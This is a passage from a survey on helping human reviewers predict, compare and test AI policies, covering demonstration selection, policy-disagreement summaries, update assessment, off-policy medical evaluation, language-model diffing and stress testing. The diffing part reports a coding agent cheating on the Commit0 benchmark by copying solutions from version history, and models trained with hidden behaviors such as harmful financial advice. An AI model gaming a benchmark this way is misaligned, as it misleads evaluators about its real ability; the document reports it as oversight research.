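Some demonstrations rule out many more possible rewards than others. A route across a map without mud shows only that steps carry a penalty. Brown and Niekum found that, in a grid of six squares, a single route from the top right corner revealed as much about the reward as the entire policy, while a route from a different square did not rule out that both kinds of square carried the same penalty.

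Cakmak and Lopes's earlier method, published in 2012, repeatedly added whichever demonstration most reduced the volume of weights still possible. Brown and Niekum identify two problems with it. First, volumes are hard to estimate when there are many features. Second, if two actions are equally good and the demonstrations include both, the inequalities confine the weights to a flat slice with no volume. The algorithm then stops, even if the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about the other features.

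Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, avoids measuring volumes. It computes all the half-spaces that the complete policy implies and discards the redundant ones. It then generates candidate demonstrations from each starting state and records which of the remaining half-spaces each one establishes. Finally, it repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most half-spaces not yet covered, until none are left.

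They compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features, using a computer program as the learner. Each demonstration was a single move.

| Method | Average number of moves shown | States where the learner then chose wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 sample points | 5.15 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million sample points | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
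| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The older method chose smaller sets because it stopped too soon. A program that draws every valid inference can learn almost an entire policy on a grid of 81 squares from about 17 well-chosen moves. Brown and Niekum did not test the sets on people.

### Allowing for human learners

People can't draw every valid inference, so a set of examples chosen for a perfect learner may be far too small for them. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* with a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car's reward balanced distance from another car against factors such as speed changes and turning. In most of the 21,216 possible scenes, the other car never got in the way, so the car's driving revealed little about this balance. In the remaining scenes, the car had to choose between two strategies,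 such as merging ahead of the other car or behind it.

The algorithm selected just one scene for a perfect learner. Every other reward under consideration would have produced a slightly different path there, so seeing that one path ruled them all out. A person would not notice such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried models of a less exact learner, who keeps a reward in mind as long as its best path is close enough to the one shown. The models differed in how they measured closeness and in whether a poor fit eliminated a reward or only made it less likely.

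The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched scenes chosen for one type of learner, then predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new scenes and rated their confidence. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. People scored best when the scenes were chosen using a learner model that measured the physical distance between paths and eliminated rewards whose paths were too far away. They scored significantly higher than people taught with the single scene (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues chose this model for the comparison because it had done best of five in the same data, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

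They then compared it with a set of eight random scenes, which 28 people watched. The taught group did better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Showing more examples did not seem to help, as the number shown had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

The researchers found a likely reason in the pattern of mistakes. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged ahead. On scenes that called for merging behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues changed the algorithm so that, once further scenes taught the learner model little, it added examples of any strategy it had not yet shown. They tested this change on 53 more people. People shown scenes chosen this way did better than people shown random scenes (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple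 comparisons). People shown random scenes with one example of every strategy did not do significantly better than those shown ordinary random scenes (p = 0.159).

This is weak evidence for the learner model and somewhat better evidence that coverage matters, which would also fit the better results from the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS. If a policy can do either of two things in a type of situation, a reviewer who has seen only one of them may be worse off than one who has never seen that situation.

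### Adapting to what the viewer already believes

After watching the taxi make its first detour, a viewer knows that it avoids mud but not how far it will go to do so. They might expect a long detour on the next map, so a clip of the taxi driving straight through the mud would correct that expectation. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can miss the value of this clip because it compares the taxi's route with alternatives that differ by one action and then return to the taxi's own policy, such as moving aside and coming straight back. A person is more likely to imagine a complete detour.

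Lee and colleagues' method selects demonstrations based on the routes a viewer would expect. The program samples reward weights that the viewer might have in mind and works out the best route for each. It compares these routes with every demonstration it could show and picks the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the viewer's possible beliefs. It then updates its estimate of those beliefs and repeats. The team also tested feature scaffolding, which introduces features gradually. The first demonstrations might concern only mud and steps, the next only battery charging and steps, and the last all three. The team's earlier version of scaffolding, in 2021, had not significantly improved learning.

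In the study, 216 people learned the policies of three simple robots and drew the route each robot would take on six new maps. Abstract shapes and colors stood in for things like mud, so that people could not rely on what they already knew. The researchers told participants which features mattered but not how much each one mattered. On the hardest maps, people who had seen demonstrations chosen to differ from their expectations drew the best route 44% of the time, compared with 37% for the older method. On the easiest maps they did worse, drawing the best route 83% of the time compared with 90%. The two methods did not differ significantly overall, and the new one took more mental effort. Feature scaffolding had no significant effect.

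The researchers calculated that the demonstrations in every group narrowed the possible weights equally, so a perfect learner would have done just as well with any of them. The differences on easy and hard maps must therefore come from how people learn, which the half-spaces do not describe. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations may have been too surprising for people to follow.

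The study did produce a useful measure of how hard it is for a viewer to predict the best route on a map. It calculates how many of the reward weights the viewer might believe in would lead to that route. People drew the best route on 86% of the maps rated easy, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated hard. They were also less confident on the harder maps. Someone testing reviewers could use such a measure to avoid asking only easy questions.

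A fixed set of demonstrations can't be adjusted when a viewer misunderstands one of them. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests during the lesson. Their program tracks what the viewer believes with a particle filter, a large collection of guesses called particles, each of which is a possible set of reward weights. After a demonstration, the program lowers the probability of each particle that doesn't fit it, and lowers it more the further the particle is from fitting. Over time, the program replaces unlikely particles with new ones close to the likely ones.

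Test answers update the particles in the same way. Suppose most particles put the penalty for crossing mud between 2 and 4 steps, and the viewer draws a route through mud that saves only 2 steps. This suggests the viewer thinks the penalty is less than 2 steps. The program shows the right route next to the viewer's, gives another demonstration on the same point and sets a new test. If the viewer fails again, the program continues with tests and corrections until the viewer passes one.

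The analysis covered 204 people in three equal groups. One group saw a fixed series of demonstrations, another also took tests and saw corrections, and the third had the full program with extra demonstrations and repeated tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group. The researchers measured regret, the difference in reward between the best route and the route a person drew.

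| Group | Average regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Fixed demonstrations | 0.42 |
| Tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full program | 0.24 |

The full program reduced regret by 43% compared with fixed demonstrations (p = 0.027), mostly in the harder of the two games. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The 43% reduction is the clearest success among these teaching studies, but it does not show that the particle filter was responsible. The tests in the lesson asked people to draw routes, as the final test did, so some of the benefit may have come from practice. Lee and colleagues also found that the three groups rated their understanding of the policy similarly, so people had become more accurate without noticing it, as in the studies of critical states.

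In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe a later method that tracks a viewer's beliefs and favors actions the policy is likely to take but the viewer would not expect. They tested it with a simulated viewer and left human studies and comparisons with existing teaching methods for later.

### When the assumed learner is wrong

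All of these methods assume that viewers try to work out the policy's reward. People may instead simply recall the most similar example they have seen and expect the policy to take the same action. A viewer who has seen the taxi avoid mud once might then expect it to avoid mud on any map that looks similar, even if the detour takes ten steps. The best examples for such a viewer are spread out so that every new situation resembles one of them, while someone inferring rewards is best served by examples that distinguish one possible reward from another.

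*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* compared the two kinds of learner, first with computer programs. The programs usually reconstructed the policy much better from examples that suited their way of learning. On nine gridworld questions that people later answered, the programs predicted 78% and 100% of the actions correctly with matching examples, but only 11% and 22% with examples meant for the other kind of learner. The mismatch did no harm in a few cases, including one in Pac-Man.

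The researchers then gave 147 people one of two tasks. In the first, a policy chose among four drug combinations for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements, with the names disguised. In their written explanations, 78% of participants described copying similar cases and only one described inferring goals. People who saw examples chosen for imitation predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for people who saw examples chosen for reward inference and 25% expected from guessing.

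In the second task, a gridworld with colored squares, 27% of participants described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The choice of examples made almost no difference, with participants getting 38% right after one set and 37% after the other. Those who described inferring rewards got 66% right and those who described imitation got 27%, but these groups had only 20 and 11 members, and people who reason about rewards may have been better at the task anyway.

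So the right set of examples depends on the task and the person, and even well-matched examples don't guarantee good predictions. Even in the HIV task, people with the better examples were wrong more than half the time. In the gridworld, some participants thought the policy was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colors mattered. A model of the learner can be right about how people reason but wrong about which features they notice. Huang and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2017 that people watching their car might be learning its actions directly as well as its goals.

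People may also learn differently if they know that someone chose the examples to help them. The section on how selected examples mislead covers this effect.

### Teaching with wrong demonstrations

Mathematics teachers sometimes show students a wrong solution and ask them to find the mistake. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with robot policies. 39 people learned the policies of a taxi and of a robot that could use a skateboard. They all saw the same demonstrations and took tests on the same maps during the lesson, but the test task differed among three groups. The control group drew the robot's route. The second group drew the route and explained it. The third group first saw a wrong route, based on common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data, and had to explain the error before drawing and explaining the right route.

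The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The type of test had no significant effect on how many routes people got right immediately after the lesson (p = 0.528) or one day later (p = 0.873). Over that day, the average number of right answers fell in the control group and rose in the other two, but neither the change in right answers (p = 0.590) nor the change in regret (p = 0.234) differed significantly between groups. The abstract nevertheless presents the changes in right answers as a sign that wrong demonstrations and explanations improve "retention of the policy over time".

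Only 30 people returned for the second test, including eight from the group that explained its answers, so a few individuals could have produced the trend. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group. It is still unclear whether wrong demonstrations help people remember a policy.

Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Together with the results of the HIV task, this suggests that people infer rewards more readily when they know what the features are and can see the trade-offs on a map. So it would be risky to prepare a review set for an unfamiliar technical task on the assumption that reviewers will reason about rewards.

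### Testing the policy directly

The half-spaces can also be used to test the policy, without anyone having to learn how it behaves. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, where an examiner asks questions and checks the student's answers instead of supplying them as a teacher would. The aim is to find a short list of questions that any policy with the right values would pass and any other policy would fail.

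In their definition, a policy is exactly aligned with a person if it is optimal under that person's reward. A looser version lets the policy fall short of optimal by up to a chosen amount, but that limit applies in every state. A policy that does well on average would still fail if it exceeded the limit in a single state, such as beside a stairwell.

Suppose a manager thinks one muddy square is as bad as three extra steps. If a taxi only ever has to choose between one muddy square and a detour of two or four steps, two questions are enough to test it. It should strictly prefer two extra steps to the mud, and strictly prefer the mud to four extra steps. If the taxi's reward makes mud exactly as bad as two steps, it would pass a test that only required the short detour to be at least as good as the mud, but it might still drive through the mud. A taxi with a reward of zero for everything has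 the same problem on every map. Brown and colleagues therefore remove these borderline cases before constructing the test.

They prove that an efficient exact test exists when the robot acts optimally for a reward that is a weighted sum of features the person also uses. The examiner must also be able to ask for the robot's weights, its rewards, the values it assigns to states and actions, or its preferences between routes. Watching the robot's actions is generally not enough for an exact test, because a taxi that is indifferent between two routes may happen to take the right one every time the examiner looks.

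Most trained policies do not meet these conditions, because they make mistakes and so are not exactly optimal for any simple reward. Many also cannot report their preferences, and the proof assumes that the robot's answers match how it will act. Brown and colleagues offer approximate tests for policies that the examiner can only observe, but these do not give the same guarantee. Language-model agents are even further from meeting the conditions, because they usually have no short list of features whose weights determine what they do. Research on teaching people about language models' errors takes a different approach, which the section on patterns of failure describes.

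### Predicting a policy and judging it

The user studies in this section measured only whether people could predict a policy, not whether the policy was any good. When Lee and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the demonstrations, they even called the robot's policy the best strategy in the game. A reviewer who has learned that the taxi treats one muddy square like three extra steps can predict its routes very well, but to judge whether three is the right number, the reviewer would also need to know what mud does to the packages and how long customers are willing to wait.

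Brown and colleagues make this explicit by using two rewards, the robot's and the person's. A reviewer can learn about the robot's reward from demonstrations but has to supply their own. Many people can't state their values as numbers, but they could still say what they would want the taxi to do on a particular map before seeing what it does. If the taxi did something different, they would learn something about the policy that they would not learn from predicting its behavior correctly.

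A teaching set can also leave out what a judge most needs to see. It conveys trade-offs among features the researchers listed in advance, so if the taxi splashes pedestrians and none of the features involves pedestrians, the algorithm won't favor a clip of the splashing. The set also leaves out incompetence, because the method assumes the policy is good at pursuing its goals. People can't use the set to estimate how often the taxi gets stuck, because the algorithm picks demonstrations for how much they reveal about the reward.

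Teaching is therefore most useful for someone who will work alongside a policy or supervise it, and needs to predict what it will do. A company can check whether a supervisor has learned enough just by running the policy in new situations and comparing its actions with the supervisor's predictions, even if nobody has settled whether the policy is good. Deployment decisions are different, because one serious failure can be enough to reject a policy, even if the reviewer doesn't understand what it was trying to do.

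## Showing cases where two policies act differently

Reviewers can often say which of two policies is better even when they can't say whether a policy is good. Companies face a choice between two policies whenever they replace a system with a new version. An obvious approach is to summarize each policy separately and compare the summaries.

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, explain why comparing separate summaries of two policies can fail. HIGHLIGHTS, which picks clips of the states where the choice of action matters most, may pick the same kinds of state for both policies. For example, two competent cleaning robots would both score the squares beside the stairwell highest and turn away from it. Their summaries would look alike even if one robot got stuck on every carpet. If the summaries showed different places, the reviewer wouldn't know what the other robot would have done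 in each place.

### Finding the disagreements

Amitai and Amir's method puts both policies in the same situation. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

1. The first policy, called the leader, plays an episode. At every state, the program checks which action the second policy would take.
2. If the two actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the second policy take over for a fixed number of steps (five in one of the games they used, ten in the other).
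3. The program goes back to the saved state, and the leader continues until the next disagreement.
4. After ten episodes, the policies swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game come up at all.
5. The program ranks the pairs of continuations by how far apart they end and shows the top five, leaving out pairs that overlap too much.

The ranking uses both policies' Q-values. One policy's Q-values might run from 0 to 20 and the other's from −100 to 500, so the program first rescales each set to run from 0 to 1. It then values a state by adding the two policies' highest rescaled Q-values there. Suppose two robots, each following one of the policies, take different actions at a doorway. Five moves later, the first robot is in a state where the policies' highest rescaled Q-values are 0.9 and 0.8, and the second is in a state where they are 0.5 and 0.6. The disagreement's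 score is the difference between the two states' values, 1.7 − 1.1 = 0.6.

Comparing the ends of the clips filters out disagreements that lead to the same result. One policy may overtake a truck on the left and the other on the right, and each may put a low value on the other's choice. If both cars are in the same place ten steps later, the disagreement scores zero. But a disagreement also gets a low score if its consequences take more than ten steps to appear, or if neither policy has learned about them, as with the stairwell that looked like a dark rug.

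In the first of two user studies, 74 people compared three policies for Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The policies averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each policy, and the other watched disagreement clips with both frogs on the same screen. The disagreement group chose the better policy significantly more often in all three pairs (p was about 0.00002 for both pairs that included the strongest policy and 0.018 for the third). Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group apparently thought the strongest policy was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs.

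Only one group saw the policies side by side, so some of the improvement may come from the display rather than the choice of clips. The right answer for the third pair is also uncertain, because the averages of 55,000 and 50,000 came from just ten games each.

The second study showed 45 people both kinds of summary and asked which of two driving policies showed more of a certain trait. People answered significantly better with disagreement clips in one comparison (p = 0.014), but Amitai and Amir attribute most of this to chance. One car had learned to keep its distance from others, and all its HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show it in the bottom lane. On a question in the other comparison, people did somewhat worse with disagreement clips, though not significantly (p = 0.187). There is therefore much stronger evidence that these clips help people choose the better policy than that they help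 people describe how the policies differ. People's confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two methods in either study.

Choosing clips for contrast probably matters most when the policies are similar. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), people ranked three robots. Among those who saw clips not selected for contrast, 80% agreed that it was easy to tell the worst robot from the middle one, but only 35% agreed that it was easy to tell the middle one from the best.

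### Judging whether an update helped

People who train a system by correcting it need to know whether their corrections improved it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with an agent that collected colored balls on a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for touching lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these values. They watched the agent play on one board and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The program then chose an update from six policies trained in advance, picking the available one that agreed most with the corrections.

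The researchers told participants that the new policy could be worse than the old one. Each person went through five rounds. The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group of 69 was told only that the agent had changed, and received every update automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the board where they had given feedback (62 people), another on a random board (76), and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most (73).

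The researchers scored each choice against two questions. The general question was which policy did better on average across 18 boards, and the local question was which did better on the feedback board.

| Question | Effect of the update | Correct after seeing the feedback board | Correct after seeing the board of greatest contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Worse | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Local | Better | 89.8% | 77.7% |

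Both differences were significant (p = 0.0002 and p = 0.004). The tests treated choices as independent although each person made several, so the p-values are somewhat too low, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points. The contrast board had only a small advantage on the general question when the update had helped, and the two displays did not differ reliably on the local question when the update had made things worse.

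The 42.0% is worse than chance. Solomon and colleagues point out that people tend to assume an update is an improvement. The feedback board probably reinforces this assumption, because the program chose the new policy for agreeing with corrections made on that board. In the group that received updates automatically, 74% of updates raised the score on the feedback board, but only 65% raised the average across all boards. Someone who accepted every update would therefore have judged overall improvement correctly about 65% of the time, but would never have caught a harmful update.

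After five rounds, agents in the contrast group averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the group that saw no demonstrations. Participants then chose whether to play a final game for a bonus themselves or let their agent play it. In the contrast group, those who relied on the agent had significantly better agents than those who did not. There was no significant difference in the other two groups.

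People's satisfaction did not track their accuracy. The average satisfaction rating was 4.98 for the feedback board, 4.90 for the contrast board and 4.61 for a random board, with no significant differences. People rated the feedback board higher than the contrast board for showing how their corrections had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). The feedback board probably showed this better, but it left them much worse at recognizing harmful updates.

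### When the largest difference points the wrong way

The program could find the board with the greatest contrast because it had the true scoring rule. With that rule, it could also have averaged the scores on all 18 boards and reported which policy was better. Real reviewers are needed mainly when nobody has such a rule. Whoever prepares the examples then has to use a less reliable substitute, such as the policies' own Q-values, which Amitai and Amir's method uses.

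Even with the right scoring rule, the largest difference can point in the opposite direction from the average. Suppose an update has the following effects:

| Boards | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ordinary boards | 6 points each | 7 points each | +1 each |
| 1 board with a narrow path through lava | 8 points | −2 points | −10 |
| Average of all 18 | 6.11 points | 6.50 points | +0.39 |

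The new policy loses by 10 points on the board with the greatest contrast, so a reviewer who saw only that board would probably reject an update that raises the average. A board chosen at random would have a 17 in 18 chance of showing the new policy ahead. If all the changes had the opposite sign, the contrast board would lead the reviewer to accept an update that lowers the average.

Rejecting the update might still be right if the 10 points represent a robot falling down the stairs, but the contrast board misleads a reviewer who wants to know which policy will do better in ordinary use. Showing a few random boards next to it would help the reviewer see that the large loss is unusual. Solomon and colleagues tested only six policies in one small game, and the advantage they found must also depend on how often the largest difference and the average agreed, which could vary a lot between tasks.

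### Comparing a new policy with past decisions

A hospital can't try a new treatment policy on patients just to see where it differs from what its doctors do, but researchers can estimate how well the policy would have done from records of the doctors' decisions and what happened next. These estimates can be badly wrong, so two research groups developed ways to choose records for a medical expert to check.

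In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) look for patients whose outcome would have been very different under the new policy. Their program learns from the records how patients respond to treatment. For each patient, it infers what chance events could have led to the actual outcome. It then replays the case with the same chance events but the new policy's treatments, so a patient who died in the record may survive in the replay.

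The records alone can't determine what should happen in a replay. Suppose a patient ended up in condition 2 after one treatment. The alternative treatment has the same 25% probability of leading to condition 2, but it lowers the probability of condition 3 from 30% to 25% and raises that of condition 4 from 20% to 50%. One causal model implies that this patient would have ended up in condition 3, another implies condition 4, and both fit the data equally well. Oberst and Sontag rule out condition 3 by assuming that the outcome can change only to one that has become more likely relative to the actual outcome. This assumption seems reasonable, but no data can test it.

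One test of the method used 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated doctors had full information and made nearly optimal decisions. The new policy learned from their records, but without data on blood sugar or diabetes. It was much worse than the doctors, but standard estimates rated it better, and the average result of the replays was similarly optimistic.

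In about 10% of cases, the patient died in the record but survived in the replay under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these cases and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick recovery because it had no blood sugar readings. A doctor reviewing the replay with the full chart could have spotted the mistake, but no doctors took part in the experiment, so it is unclear how often they would catch such mistakes.

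Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues object in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) that this approach does not tell the expert which part of a patient's history to examine. Their method measures how much the policy's estimated value would change if a single transition were removed. A transition consists of a patient's condition, the treatment and the condition that followed. If the estimate is −10 and removing a transition changes it to −9, the transition has an influence of 10%. Experts see the transitions with an influence above 5% and judge whether they are typical of how patients respond.

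The researchers applied this to the records of 346 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Of 6,863 transitions, six exceeded the influence limit, one of them at 29%. In that case, a patient's blood pressure had apparently dropped sharply and the staff had not responded. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient's other readings were normal and concluded that the low reading was either an error or a harmless fluctuation. In another, treatment seemed to come too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected these records, neither transition had a high influence.

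Gottesman and colleagues' method helps an expert decide whether to trust an estimate, whereas Oberst and Sontag's can also expose a dangerous treatment decision. Finding no influential transitions is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. If a faulty device slightly overstated every patient's blood pressure, no single transition would stand out, but the estimate could still be wrong. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses many ways an estimate can fail.

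### Comparing versions of a language model

Anyone with access to two versions of a language model can send the same prompts to both. Several methods published in 2026 use another language model to read the pairs of answers and describe the differences.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected each pair of models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one of the methods they compared, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence. They then used 500 new prompts to measure how often the behavior described in each sentence occurred (frequency) and, when it did, how often the sentence named the right model (accuracy).

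The method compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and found that the preview version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. Another comparison involved a model trained on risky financial advice. The statement that this model gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. A reviewer who read only the statement might think the model gave harmful advice all the time. If they instead read its answers to 20 random prompts, they would have about a 50% chance of seeing none.

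*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. A language model reads a statement about how two models differ, then scores new answers by which of the two they seem to come from. The method keeps only statements that help the language model tell the two apart, with a correction for the number of statements tested. In one case, researchers had made ten edits to the factual knowledge of a small, older model. Conventional yes-or-no questions showed almost no change in its attitudes, but the method found that the edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm. The political topics matched the subjects of some of the edits.

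The method also needs to avoid reporting differences that do not exist. Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 statements passed the test on questions about values and personality. About 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked the models to complete factual text, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer or less accurate answers.

Comparisons on a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts and follows up on differences it finds. The agent reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline details when refusing requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. When given two identical models, the agent seldom reported a difference. In tests with planted behaviors,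 it was better at identifying a behavior than the conditions that triggered it, which is a serious weakness if a supervisor needs to know when to step in.

Researchers trained one model to assume that the user was a woman. Neither Kempf and colleagues nor Google DeepMind detected this behavior, though both found side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later found in their data that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts.

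Developers choosing a coding agent may care most about how it handles their own kind of work. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 16 users' recorded coding sessions with three different agents. Because the agents behaved differently from the original one, a language model played the user and adapted the replies. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 people changed their ranking of the agents, and 10 changed their first choice. The study did not establish whether the new rankings were better. In about half of the replays in a separate test, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

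Comparing actions can also uncover cheating. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that describes each action in general terms and directs reviewers to the kinds of action that one group of agents takes more often than the others. On the coding benchmark Commit0, this revealed that an agent built on MiniMax-M2.5 was copying the original solutions from the project's version history. After the maintainers removed the history, the agent's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three benchmarks, reviewers following the tool's suggested order would find a confirmed case of cheating after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. Many of the differences the tool finds are harmless, so a person still has to judge them.

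Four other models also lost about 12 percentage points without the history. If every model had copied from it equally often, the comparison would not have singled out any of them. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents side by side, has the same limitation, because two agents that fail in the same way tie. Testing each model separately can reveal these shared failures. Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) runs identical tests on models from many companies, for a few dollars or less per model. One test gives coding agents an instruction that contradicts the project's documentation. Some agents always followed the instruction without comment, and others never did. A test like this would expose the problem even if every agent had it, but only because someone had thought to look for it.

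## Searching for failures and unfamiliar situations to show

Comparing two policies won't reveal a failure they share, and a random sample will probably miss a rare one. If the policy runs in a simulator, a search program can look for failures directly. For the cleaning robot, the program might move the furniture, dim the lights or wet the floor, run the robot, and use the result to decide what to change next.

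In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe three aims for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They call a failing episode a counterexample because it disproves the claim that the system never breaks a given rule. The aim of the search largely determines which counterexample a reviewer sees.

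### From any failure to the most likely one

The program needs more than a pass/fail result for each run, because at first every run may pass. Designers often score a run by how close it came to failing, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, or between the robot and the edge of the stairwell. The program can then build on whatever brought the robot closer to the edge.

This kind of search may find failures that a reviewer learns very little from. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane too late for us to avoid it. They want the search to account for how likely each situation is, which a designer can do by subtracting points for unlikely ones. In the invented example below, the score measures damage to the robot, and the penalty is a number of points for each tenfold drop in likelihood.

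| Situation | Damage score | Chance per run | Total, no penalty | Total, penalty 5 | Total, penalty 15 | Total, penalty 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor kicks the robot down the stairs | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 100 | 55 | −35 | −125 |
| Wet floor and a broken sensor | 90 | 1 in 1 million | 90 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Low sun dazzles the camera | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 15 | −15 |
| Ordinary run, no fall | 0 | Nearly 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

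Without a penalty, the building manager would see the kick and might reasonably ignore it. A penalty of 5 would show the manager the wet floor, and a penalty of 15 would show the low sun, which is the failure the manager most needs to know about. With a penalty of 25, the ordinary run scores highest, so the manager would see no failure.

Lee and colleagues designed adaptive stress testing to avoid that last result. A second program learns by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances at each step, such as how another pilot flies. It earns a large fixed reward if the run ends in failure, and otherwise loses more points the further the run stayed from failure. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run gets the highest total, regardless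 of how severe the failure is.

The second program may still learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, studied this problem with a simulated car and a pedestrian crossing the road. Their search, which did not use the distance between the two, found failures in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods could not.

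The "most likely" failure is also only the most likely one that the search found. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a newer search method found likelier failures than an older one. The ranking also depends on a model of how common each situation is. A model based on a building with small windows will underestimate how common low sun is.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters for near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and found them in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. Developers could learn about a specific weakness from this example,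 but 18% is far above the actual rate. In almost six million simulated encounters run without a search, another version of the system had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Some failures happen without any warning sign that a search could use as a score. To find such failures, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used records from the agent's training, when earlier versions of it failed more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from each starting situation. They then tested the final agent by repeatedly drawing a batch of ordinary starting situations and running the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, until it failed.

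The method was tested on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated human body, which had to stay standing.

| Median number of episodes needed | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure with random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |

In the median case, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for standing. The standing agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and testing it on that many random episodes would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This worked for most of the standing agents, but one of the five had learned to handle all those situations and still failed in others.

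The predictor can also help reviewers choose between policies. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the standing agent, 36 never fell in random testing, so those tests could not rank them. Testing with the predictor revealed the weak versions quickly and made the choice more than three times as reliable.

This approach depends on weaker agents failing in ways similar to the final one. Suppose early versions of the cleaning robot fell because they turned clumsily near the stairs, while the final version falls only when low sun blinds its camera. The predictor would keep selecting tests with tight corners and might never select one at sunset.

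### Sampling situations that produce a chosen behavior

A reviewer may want to see a policy's typical failures rather than one extreme case. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. A tester in New York City would learn more from seeing it swerve less violently for a pedestrian.

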